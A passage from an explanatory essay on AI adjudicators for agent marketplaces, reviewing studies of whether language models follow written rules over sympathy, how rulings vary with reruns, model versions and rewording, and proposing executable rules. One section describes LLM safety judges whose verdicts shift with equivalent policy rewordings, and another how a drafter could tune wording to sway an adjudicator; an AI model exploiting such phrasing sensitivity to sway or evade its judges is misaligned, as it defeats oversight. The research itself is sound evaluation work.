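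In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

GPT-4o's decisions varied with the precedent, which belongs to the rules *R*, while the judges' decisions varied with the defendant's character, which belongs to *X*, the things that should not count. GPT-4o is now an old model, and because the precedent was weak, a strong response to it is not clearly good law. The model's resistance to the sympathetic details is still notable, because those details strongly influenced experienced judges. Posner and Saran's summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025),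 argues that courts should use AI to support human judges instead of replacing them.

Posner offered an explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He thinks models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions and never see what actually influenced the judges. That fits the war crimes experiment, where the written reasons left out the defendant. His explanation is still a conjecture. If it is right, a model's strictness comes from the style of its training texts and might not carry over to a trading platform's own rules.

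Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case with a clearer legal answer. The case comes from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a dispute over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other. The judge sat in a third state and had to choose which state's law applied. A judge in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which is a rule, while a judge in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is a standard. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

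In the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that judges followed the law about 77 per cent of the time under the Wyoming rule and less than half the time under the South Dakota standard. Sympathy had no measurable effect. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted, Klerman and Spamann add that judges favoured plaintiffs somewhat under both the rule and the standard, and that judges who should have used the standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule.

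Posner and Saran found that the 61 judges reached the legally correct result in 52 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 100 per cent, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every condition, but some other models did not. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges because it counts every departure from the law as an error. Posner and Saran concede that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion that the standard grants.

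A perfect score here is good evidence that GPT-5 can work out which law applies. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 will apply a rule against a sympathetic party, because the sympathetic details did not sway the human judges either and may have been too mild to sway anyone.

### The instruction decides which norm governs

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, test conflicts between law and fairness more directly. They ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mix of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

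Unlike the people, the models did not balance law and justice. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, the same models disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the people but made little difference to the models. The models became somewhat less formalistic when asked to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. Even then, they stayed far more rigid than the people, and their decisions varied much less.

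This is reassuring for a seller's agent deciding whether to accept a job only if the instruction is known in advance. Going by Katz and Zamir's findings, if the platform instructs its adjudicator to "apply the attached terms", the adjudicator would probably order the 40-dollar refund, whether or not a student is involved. If the instruction is to "reach a just result", it would probably order payment for the 9,700 good records. The file and the terms are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on a one-sentence instruction that the parties may never have seen.

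The published rules therefore have to include the instruction to the adjudicator as well as the terms of the deal. The instruction has to be settled before the parties deal with each other, and it can't be changed for a particular case. In practice, that means binding whoever writes it. For example, the hash in the American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol would prove which terms the agents had agreed to, but it would cover the instruction only if the hashed text included it. Looking only for instructions that mention fairness would not be enough, because a request to "decide as an experienced judge would" sounds neutral but resembles one of the prompts that made the models less strict.

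Some of the models' formalism could also come from a preference for strict enforcement rather than from treating rules as binding. *AI and the Law*, Katz's research page, describes a related experiment on contracts in which one party faced hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as correct both legally and morally. A model with that preference will enforce a harsh deadline whether or not it treats the deadline as binding. A lenient rule, such as a term that splits the payment when a seller falls slightly short, would be a better test because the model would have to follow it against its preference. Preference can't fully explain Katz and Zamir's results, since their models decided differently when told to do justice.

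### Advice without a rule

In one experiment, five leading models disagreed wildly about the same contract, which seems at first to contradict all this. Rizner describes the study, which he ran with Matthew Krzus using 158,388 requests for advice, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. The question was whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable offer if they could pay damages that leave the other side no worse off and still come out ahead. Lawyers call this efficient breach.

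GPT-5 advised breach 100 per cent of the time, a Gemini Pro model 71.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about 2,001 dollars, so arithmetic does not explain the difference. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, suggests that the models differ in their norms, with some treating a contract as an option to perform or pay, as the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes did, and others treating it as a moral promise.

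The models in this study had no governing rule to apply. They were advising a party who could lawfully choose either course, so nothing in *R* settled the answer and the models relied on their own leanings. An adjudicator, by contrast, rules on a breach that has already happened, and the terms lay down what follows from it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 could disagree completely about whether a seller should walk away from a deal and still order the same refund under a term that requires one, but Rizner and Krzus did not test this.

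Their study does measure how much models can differ when the rules don't settle a case. If the published terms leave a gap, the choice of model may decide who wins, and a platform that changes its model may in effect change the law it applies. Rizner recommends that parties name a "model of record" in advance, which would help but would leave the wording of the prompt open. An instruction to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of advising breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0.

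Terms can also influence a model without requiring anything of it. Some of the contracts had a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for not performing. Adding one raised the rate at which models advised breach by 8.9 points on average. The models seem to have treated the price as permission to breach, much as people did in earlier experiments.

### Reversing the rule

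Companies that sell AI adjudicators can try to show that their products follow the law by running them on a set of cases and grading the results. In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) gave 100 hypothetical disputes to Arbitrus.ai, an AI arbitration service priced at a flat 10,000 dollars, and graded its opinions themselves. They found no hallucinations (invented material), no incomplete answers, and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. Gandall is the chief executive of the company behind the service and McLaren is its chief technology officer, so the grades need an outside check. Even if the grades are correct, finding no hallucinations in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent.

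The larger problem is that a well-written opinion is weak evidence of what produced the result. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study wrote respectable reasons about precedent, but their decisions followed the defendant's character. An AI arbitrator that picked the more sympathetic party and then looked for authorities to support its choice could get equally good grades.

A better test reverses the rule and keeps everything else the same, including the file, the arguments and the instruction to the adjudicator. In the dataset dispute, one version of the terms would read "a record that repeats a customer number is not valid", and the other would read "a record that repeats a customer number is still valid". An adjudicator bound by the terms refunds 40 dollars under the first version and pays the seller 40 dollars under the second. An adjudicator that orders a refund both times may dislike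 duplicates or favour buyers, but its ruling did not depend on the term about duplicates.

The test also removes the flattery that comes from easy cases. Earlier, *a* stood for the share of disputes in which the rule and the adjudicator's own preference agree, and *c* for how often it follows the rule in the rest. In a reversed pair, exactly one of the two versions goes against its preference. That makes *a* one half, however sensible the original rules were. Leaving aside plain mistakes, the share of single rulings that conform is then

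*½ + ½ × c = (1 + c) / 2*,

and the share of pairs in which both rulings are right is simply *c*. An adjudicator that never follows a rule it disagrees with can look almost faultless on an ordinary caseload, but on reversed pairs it would get half its single rulings right and none of its pairs.

A tester needs controls. Deleting the rule shows how the adjudicator decides without it. The ruling should stay the same when the tester rewords the rule without changing its meaning or reruns the identical case. If it doesn't, some of the reversals will be run-to-run noise. Reversing the rule also gives some protection against memorization, because a model that merely repeats the published answer to a famous case will give that answer under both versions of the rule and fail the test.

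### What happened when researchers changed the rule

Small models have done badly at applying a rule when the outcome looks unfair. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) studied a model that grades answers to health questions against written criteria. In 1,000 conversations, they reversed the criterion and left the answer unchanged. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in 16.8 per cent of cases when one model had written the answers and 32.2 per cent when another had.

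These poor results come from a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, some may not have been true opposites. Bagaria and colleagues also tried keeping the criterion and replacing an answer that met it with one that did not. The verdict reversed in only 37.7 per cent of 493 pairs, so this judge often missed a change in the facts as well as a change in the rule. It seems to have been bad at the task in general, which is a different fault from preferring its own view to the rule.

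Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested seven open models on legal material. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. The facts suggest a breach of the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but not of the ban on torture in Article 3. A model that takes the article into account should therefore change its verdict when asked about one article instead of the other. When asked to name the governing authority, the models were correct in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers. But changing the authority changed the verdict in only 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3 to 50.0 per cent of cases about confidentiality agreements.

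An unchanged verdict can still be correct, because the same facts can breach both articles or neither, as Sadhu and colleagues point out. Their lowest figures, 0 to 21.7 per cent, come from a task in which they replaced only the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe". The right answer presumably stayed the same there, so keeping the verdict was not an error. Some of the changed verdicts are also weak evidence that the model applied the article. On one pair of articles, rewording the question changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts, while changing the article changed 31.0 to 58.6 per cent. The article had some effect beyond the wording, but a citation in a ruling is poor evidence that the cited rule decided it.

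In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), a team at eBay, tried to measure something very close to *c*. They first asked two small models to remove or allow posts without any policy, which showed the models' own preferences. They then added a written policy, either stricter or more lenient, and counted how often it changed the decision in cases where it supposedly conflicted with those preferences. The policy changed the decision in 10.2 to 80.0 per cent of these cases. The lowest figure came from Llama-3.1-8B, which kept allowing medical claims under a policy meant to restrict them.

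The method is good, but the counting probably makes the models look less responsive to the policies than they were. For each model and subject, the cases in conflict with the lenient policy and those in conflict with the strict one add up to the entire test set, so they appear to include posts that the policy would treat exactly as the model already had. For example, the strict medical policy still permits claims with mainstream support, so a model that leaves such a claim up is following the policy. A further experiment also suggests this. After Barreto and colleagues gave Llama additional training on a strict hate speech policy, it changed its decision on 75.0 per cent of the hateful posts it had previously allowed and 79.2 per cent of the offensive ones. The overall figure was only 21.3 per cent because the model changed its decision on just 5.1 per cent of posts that were neither, which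 the policy seems to give no reason to remove.

Newer commercial models respond to a change of rule more reliably. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had models read records of what AI agents had done and judge each record safe or unsafe, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Their main judges were four small, cheap models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The switch changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, and nearly all the changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Some conduct is unsafe under either policy, so a judge that applied both correctly would change fewer than 100 per cent of its verdicts. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts, by up to 9.1 percentage points more than repeating the same prompt did, so the judges were reacting to phrasing as well as content. With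 OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did.

The best evidence that capable models apply the rule they are given may come from the choice-of-law experiment. When the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, the Wyoming rule pointed to Kansas law and the South Dakota standard to Nebraska law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right in every condition, so their answers must have switched when the governing norm did, which makes the experiment effectively a reversed-rule test. However, the norms were established American law, which the models had probably met many times in training. An agent marketplace may also need its adjudicator to follow a published rule that no court has ever used.

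Training on matched pairs might help with unfamiliar rules. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a model that chooses from a menu of actions, which always includes a tempting one that the written policy forbids. After training on pairs of cases that differed in one clause, the model chose correctly in both cases for 98.7 per cent of 150 new pairs, compared with 30 per cent for the baseline. These pairs changed a condition in the situation but kept the rule the same. The paper calls changing only the rule the "decisive control" and lists it as future work.

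None of these experiments gradually increases the unfairness of following the rule, which a tester would need to do to detect an adjudicator that follows rules only up to a limit. In the dataset dispute, a tester could run both versions of the duplicate term at several file prices. If the file is priced at 3 dollars, enforcing the harsh version costs the seller 2.91 dollars' worth of good records. At 40 dollars the loss is 38.80 dollars, and at 4,000 dollars it is 3,880. An adjudicator that tolerates no more than 10 dollars' worth of unfairness would pass at the lowest price and fail at the other two, while a bound one would change its ruling when the term changed at all three prices. The tester could then add the student and the unpaid rent to the case and repeat the series.

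## Whether the same rules produce the same ruling

Reversing a rule shows whether an adjudicator's ruling changes when it should. A bound adjudicator must also give the same ruling when nothing relevant has changed. Under the repaired terms, the dataset dispute ends in a full refund of 40 dollars. If the adjudicator would have ruled for the seller's agent an hour later, the ruling depended on something other than the terms.

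Even when the facts and the requirements of the rules stay the same, a ruling can change if the operator reruns the same model, switches to another company's model, moves to a newer version, or rewords the rules. All four belong to *X*, the things that should make no difference.

The effect of changing the model, its version or the wording is hard to separate from run-to-run noise, the share of rulings that change when the same adjudicator decides the same cases again. Any comparison takes at least two runs, and some of the differences between them would have appeared even if nothing had changed. A tester therefore has to measure the noise first.

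### Running the same case twice

A language model often produces different outputs from identical input, even at the setting meant to prevent this. The model writes its answer one piece of text at a time and normally chooses each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely piece. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and the question of who should win. Even at temperature zero, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes named different winners when given the same question again.

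Those models are now old, and more recent ones vary widely in consistency. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the version and temperature of four models and had each judge the same pairs of answers ten times. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent. Ayyagari did not establish the cause, but one possibility is that a server processes many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the rounding in its arithmetic. If so, a party could lose a close case because of other customers' requests to the model at the same moment.

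An average noise rate doesn't show which cases are unsteady. If an adjudicator pays the seller with probability *p* in a particular case, two runs of that case disagree with probability

*2 × p × (1 − p)*.

An adjudicator's noise rate on a case is 0 when it always rules the same way and one half when the ruling is a coin toss. An average rate of 5 per cent could mean that rulings vary slightly in every case, or that they never vary in nine cases out of ten and are a coin toss in the tenth. Ayyagari's results are closer to the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 per cent of its verdicts overall but about 40 per cent on the items where its verdicts ever varied, which implies that they varied on roughly one item in eight. Disputes that reach an adjudicator are more likely than most to be close, so a noise rate measured on ordinary cases probably understates the rate for these disputes.

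### A wargame with fixed dice

The amount of discretion an adjudicator has may affect the noise in its rulings more than the choice of model does. The evidence comes from wargames, in which players announce what they want to attempt and an adjudicator decides whether it works. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) took 378 actions from nine games about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of the company Hugging Face. For each action, the player states the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. The adjudicator uses these to set a target for the roll of a 20-sided die, which determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein replayed every action with its original die roll, so any change in outcome came from the adjudicator.

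One method was purely rule-based and used no model. It sets two numbers:

*difficulty = round((100 − stated odds in per cent) / 5) + 1*, kept between 1 and 20

*modifier = arguments for − arguments against*, kept between −3 and +3, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

The action succeeds if the die roll plus the modifier is at least as high as the difficulty. In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success, so the difficulty is 40 / 5 + 1 = 9. The die shows 10 and the modifier is 2, for a total of 12, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the numbers itself, it set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed on the same roll of 10.

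Epstein tested two methods that involve a model. In one, the model starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them if it gives a reason. In the other, it sets the difficulty from its own assessment of the action. The model gets the same information in both. Epstein ran both methods again on the same actions and dice rolls, and counted the outcomes that changed.

| Model | Adjusting the rulebook's numbers | Judging freely |
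|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A model with a starting number varies less than one without, as expected, but the size of the difference is more informative, especially compared with the effect of replacing the model. Switching from Opus 5 to Gemini changed 7.9 per cent of outcomes when the models adjusted the rulebook's numbers and 17.5 per cent when they judged freely. Some of those changes would occur anyway, because even two equivalent judges would disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself. After subtracting that, Epstein found that the switch added about 3 percentage points under either method, an effect too small to confirm with nine games. On these figures, a seller's agent choosing between platforms should ask how much freedom the adjudicator has first, and which model it uses second.

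An adjudicator can rule consistently and still depart from the rulebook. When free to adjust the rulebook's difficulty, Gemini kept it in 92.9 per cent of rulings and Opus in only 16.4 per cent. Yet Opus was more consistent than Gemini, so it must have departed from the rulebook in much the same way each time.

An unannounced model update could account for a little of the noise in Epstein's figures, because the second runs came six weeks after the first and Epstein had not fixed the models' versions. The models also ran at their default temperatures, not at zero, so the figures are a fair guide to ordinary use but not to the least noise these models can produce.

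### Why the totals hid the changes

The rule-based method passed 271 of the 378 actions, and a panel of four models passed 279. The panel reversed 40 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these reversals cancelled out, so the total changed by only 8. Opus 5, judging freely, reversed 47 outcomes and changed the total by 9.

Rulings can also change when the adjudicator stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model compared two other models' answers to a set of prompts. An identical rerun changed 21.2 per cent of the individual outcomes, while the overall score moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. That rate is probably near the top of the range, because the two models being compared were almost equally good. Ayyagari likewise found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed between runs, while the set of top-ranked models stayed the same on every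 run.

Errors in individual rulings largely cancel out over many cases, which helps someone ranking models but not the parties to a dispute, who get only one ruling. A platform could truthfully report that sellers won 60 per cent of cases in both March and April, even if a rerun would have given many of those wins to different sellers. To learn how consistent its adjudicator is, the platform has to rerun individual cases and compare the rulings on each one.

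Each member of Epstein's panel ruled separately, and the panel took the median of their implied odds of success. Removing one member at a time changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes on average, and no member had much more influence than the others. Disagreement within the panel did not indicate a doubtful ruling. The panel reversed the rulebook's outcome 9.1 per cent of the time when members were close together and 10.5 per cent of the time when they were far apart. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so its noise rate is unknown.

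The rulings also depended on how the panel combined its members' numbers. On one action the four members set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12, with modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The difficulties look far apart, but the implied chances of success were fairly close, at 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent. An early version of the panel took the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, so it could rule on a pair of numbers that no member had chosen. The two ways of combining the numbers gave different difficulties in 307 of the 378 rulings.

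### Steady and wrong

Epstein measured whether the rulings were stable, not whether they were correct, since the exercise has no correct answers and no human experts ruled on the same actions for comparison. The rule-based method was perfectly stable because a formula gives the same result every time. But the formula accepts the player's own odds without checking them, so a player who claims a 95 per cent chance gets a difficulty of 2, even if the plan is absurd. Someone could cite this as a reason to prefer the panel's rulings to the rulebook's, but the experiment can't show which are better.

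Answers about contracts can be checked for correctness. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 30 items from ten contracts, twelve times each under varying conditions. It gave the same answer all twelve times for 25 of the items, but four of those answers were wrong. Rerunning a case can therefore expose an inconsistent adjudicator, but it won't reveal a misreading of the rules that the adjudicator repeats every time.

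### Ninety-nine customer disputes

Researchers have tried both replacing the model and updating its version on real complaints. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer disputes to Kleros, where a randomly selected panel of online jurors decides them. These disputes involve problems such as unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and contested card charges. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes an experiment in which models decided 99 of these cases again, using the instructions and decision rules given to the human jurors.

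Three people from Kleros wrote the article: Federico Ast, its founder and chief executive; William George, who directs its research; and Robert Dean, who sits on its supervisory board. Their argument that disputes should go to a panel instead of a single model favors Kleros, which provides panels. They have published the data, so others can check the counts.

ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 of the 99 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' record. These totals mean that the two models agreed on at least 82 cases and that the choice of model decided between 11 and 17. A customer's overall chance of winning was more than four times as high with Claude as with ChatGPT.

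The Kleros team then ran the cases through Claude Opus 4.8, the next version. Its rulings matched those of Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. Of the eleven rulings that changed, ten switched from favouring the consumer to favouring the platform and one switched the other way, which raised the platform's share of wins from 86 to 95 per cent.

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reached the same ruling in 89 per cent of cases, mainly because both ruled for the platform in most of them. Of the 14 customers who won under Opus 4.7, ten lost under Opus 4.8. Easy cases inflate the agreement rate, just as they inflate an adjudicator's record of following rules it already agrees with.

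The article reports no second run of either version, so some of the eleven changes may be run-to-run noise. Noise probably does not explain their direction, because two runs of an unchanged model should differ about equally in both directions. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, at least ten of the eleven would favour the same side only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The writers also read the models' explanations and concluded that the newer version had a stricter and more consistent view of who must prove what. That conclusion fits the direction of the changes, though a model's explanation is weaker evidence than the pattern of its rulings.

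In one of the eleven cases, a customer disputed a payment of about 60 dollars to an online processor, charged to a Lemon card they had not used since 2022. The customer said the charge was unauthorised and pointed out that Lemon had produced no authentication record connecting them to it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer, treating this as a strong initial case of fraud that Lemon had failed to answer. Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon. It accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still bore the burden of proof. It reasoned that the payment had gone to a legitimate processor, which suggested a data breach elsewhere more than a failure by Lemon.

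The two versions had the same evidence and seem to have agreed on how strong Lemon's defence was. They differed over who loses when the evidence is thin. They also seem to have differed over what the customer had to prove, since Opus 4.7 accepted signs of fraud and Opus 4.8 required proof that Lemon was at fault. A rule can settle both questions. If Lemon's rules already did, at least one version misapplied them. If not, each version filled the gap in the rules with its own view.

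A sentence such as "Lemon must show that the customer authorised a disputed payment" would close most of that gap. The repaired dataset terms contain a similar sentence about invalid records. The rules could also specify how to read unclear wording. Opus 4.8 tended to read ambiguous contract terms in the platform's favour, but if Lemon wrote those terms, the UNIDROIT default would require reading them against Lemon.

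The article on Wolters Kluwer's site points out that a company that knows which model version tends to favour it will want to name that version in its contracts, and that consumer groups will want to resist. It proposes that parties be told which model and version will decide their case and have a way to object. A named version may also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini Pro model, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A contract that names a version therefore needs a term for what happens if that version is withdrawn.

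### Rewording the rules

The reversed-rule test uses rewording as a control, and Weng and colleagues put more care into that control than most researchers do. They took a safety policy with six criteria and had a model rewrite it in three ways. Their sample clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The first rewrite changes only the grammar, for example by making "private information" the subject. The second uses synonyms. The third puts the exception first, so the clause opens with the circumstances in which sharing is acceptable.

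Three people compared each rewrite in a sample of 500 with its original. They checked six things: how strongly the text forbids something, what it covers, what exceptions it allows, who has to justify what, what happens when there is doubt, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite of these three kinds passed only if all three people agreed that all six were unchanged. On the first attempt 97 per cent passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

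The researchers also ran the original policy three times at temperature zero to measure noise. They then calculated

*effect of rewording = share of verdicts changed by rewording − share changed by repetition*.

| Model | Changed by repetition | Further effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
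| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |

Gemini 3 Flash was among the most consistent models when the text stayed the same, but was the least consistent when the wording changed. A platform that only repeated its test cases would have rated it highly. GPT-5.4 mini varied a good deal on identical text, but changes in wording had little effect on it. Gemini's figure excludes its many replies that contained no readable verdict.

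Weng and colleagues still rate GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the five, as "fragile", partly because 31 per cent of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear-cut cases. But they didn't subtract noise from that percentage, so the rating may mostly reflect the 6.3 per cent of verdicts that changed on repetition. Such noise is also a fault in an adjudicator, but it is different from misreading a reworded rule.

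A lawyer might object that some of the rewrites change the policy's meaning. The sample clause for word substitution replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a court order can authorise a disclosure to which nobody has consented, so some of the changed verdicts could have been correct. Substituting words had only a small effect on most of the models, though. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, the largest effect came from moving the exception to the front (6.4 and 9.1 points), which should make no difference to anyone who reads the whole policy.

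Weng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that correctly refused a plainly illegal request. A model judged the agent's conduct unsafe on every run with the original policy, but safe when the policy was reworded to put the exception first. They rightly count this as a failure of the judge. By their description, though, the original verdict was wrong, and the irrelevant rewording happened to correct it.

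These results matter less for a single deal if both agents have agreed to a fixed text, because nobody can reword it before the ruling. But whoever drafts the text could first test several equivalent wordings on the adjudicator and publish the one that gives the best results for its side. The other side would see an apparently fair rule and have no way of knowing that its word order mattered. Which models did well also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected by rewording under the first policy and the most affected under the second. A platform therefore has to test its adjudicator on its own rules, since a good score on someone else's may not carry over.

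### Rewording the question

The wording of the question put to the adjudicator can matter as much as the wording of the rules. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In a typical example, from an American case, a contractor's insurance covered "landscaping", and the parties disputed whether that included installing a trampoline in a garden. The researchers put each scenario to 15 models in nine ways. They asked whether the policyholder was covered, whether the policyholder was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement to either effect, and which of two lettered options was right. They also reversed the order of the answers.

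The judgment requested was the same in every version, but only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a scenario and a model produced the same judgment all nine times. Five of those nine combinations came from GPT-4, out of its 138 scenarios.

Part of this inconsistency comes from models whose answers barely depended on the scenario. A model that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would be counted as ruling "covered" on five versions of the question and "not covered" on four. One very small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plainest version of the question, three models each gave the same judgment for every scenario, which Purushothama and colleagues compare to a stopped clock. Such a model would appear perfectly consistent on a test that only repeated that question.

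The study provides little evidence about current adjudicators. Most of the models were small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little training beyond reading large amounts of text and learning to follow instructions. They took the judgment from the first piece of text in the answer, so the models could not reason first. Some versions of the question, such as whether one disagrees that somebody is not covered, are hard for people too. In a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, changes in wording affected GPT-5's judgments relatively little when it reasoned before answering, although those judgments still differed from those of ordinary readers.

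Even a robust model should get the same question in every case of the same kind. In the dataset dispute, the buyer's agent might ask the adjudicator to confirm that the seller failed to deliver 10,000 valid records, while the seller's agent would rather ask whether the delivery met the terms. A platform can settle the wording in advance by publishing the question along with the rules and the instruction to the adjudicator. But it can't standardize everything the parties write, and their text can sway a model even when it adds nothing of substance.

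## Writing the rules as programs

The parties' arguments cannot sway an adjudicator that never reads them. A computer program can decide a case in this way, by taking a few stated facts and calculating the ruling from them. The main terms of the repaired dataset job, together with its 12:00 deadline, come to a few lines:

```
count = 0
for each record in the file:
    if every schema field is non-empty
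       and no earlier record has the same customer number:
           count = count + 1

if arrival time is after 12:00:   refund 40 dollars to the buyer
else if count is below 10,000:    refund 40 dollars to the buyer
else:                             pay 40 dollars to the seller
```

This is an executable rule, a rule written as a program so that a computer can derive the result from stated facts. For the file that arrived at 11:58, the count is 9,700 and the buyer gets the refund. The result would be the same on every run, and it would be the same if the seller were a student with rent to pay, because no line of the program refers to the seller's circumstances. In the earlier notation, the program is *f*, and *X* cannot affect its result. If someone deletes the line about customer numbers, the count rises to 10,000 and the seller gets paid, so the program passes the reversed-rule test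 by construction. Anyone with the file and the program can repeat the calculation. All this holds only while the agreed program is the one that runs, so the parties need some way to check that it is.

Writing the program also settles questions that the prose left open. A telephone field containing "unknown" is not empty, so the record counts. Customer numbers 0417 and 417 are different if the program stores them as text and identical if it stores them as numbers. The programmer may have made that choice without noticing, but did so before delivery. The seller's agent could therefore run the program on its own file at 11:50, find that 300 records fail, and fix them or warn the buyer.

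### Facts that a program cannot calculate

The program works because the repaired terms define validity by things a computer can read off the file. Suppose the buyer also requires every record to describe a business that is still trading. Somebody now has to look at evidence about each business and enter a finding, true or false. The ruling becomes

*ruling = f(R, g(E, X))*,

where *E* is the evidence and *g* is whoever makes the findings. The program still applies the rules exactly, but *X* can now affect the facts that go into it. An adjudicator that favoured the seller could no longer order payment directly, but it could find that all 10,000 businesses were trading.

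Even so, the program has narrowed the adjudicator's discretion. An adjudicator asked "Is this bakery still open?" has less room for sympathy than one asked "Who should win?", and the buyer can check the answer by calling the bakery.

Small errors in the findings can also have large effects when the rule has a sharp threshold. Suppose the seller delivers exactly 10,000 good records and the checker wrongly rejects one good record in every thousand, at random. The chance that all 10,000 pass is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The program would refund the buyer for almost every flawless file. A 1 per cent tolerance would solve this, because the checker would reject only about ten good records and the rule would allow a hundred. The burden-of-proof term would also solve it if the buyer had to show what was wrong with each rejected record.

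### Electronic institutions

Researchers were designing rule-governed marketplaces for software agents long before those agents ran on language models. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) traces the electronic institution to work by Esteva and colleagues in 2001. An electronic institution is a machine-readable statement of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. An auction built this way might accept a bid only from a registered buyer and only while the lot is open, regardless of how the buyer's agent works internally.

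Such an institution can secure a norm by regimentation, which makes breaches impossible, or by enforcement, which detects and punishes them. *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the example of a norm that passengers should buy a ticket before boarding a train. A barrier that opens only for ticket holders regiments the norm. A guard who fines passengers without tickets, and throws off those who refuse to pay, enforces it. Regimentation isn't always possible, and it leaves no room for emergencies in which, for example, a driver has good reason to break the speed limit.

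An escrow contract already limits what an adjudicator can do. Under the basic ERC-8183 contract, an evaluator cannot split the payment but is free to choose who gets it. An executable rule removes that choice too, because the program sends the instruction to the contract. No program can force a seller to supply good data, however, so the contract can only withhold payment from a seller who doesn't.

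### The governance graph

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built an electronic institution for language models and tested it in a simulated market. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind it in a companion paper with the same main title. They doubt that training and prompts can keep capable agents following rules, and propose changing the agents' surroundings so that compliance is in the agents' interest.

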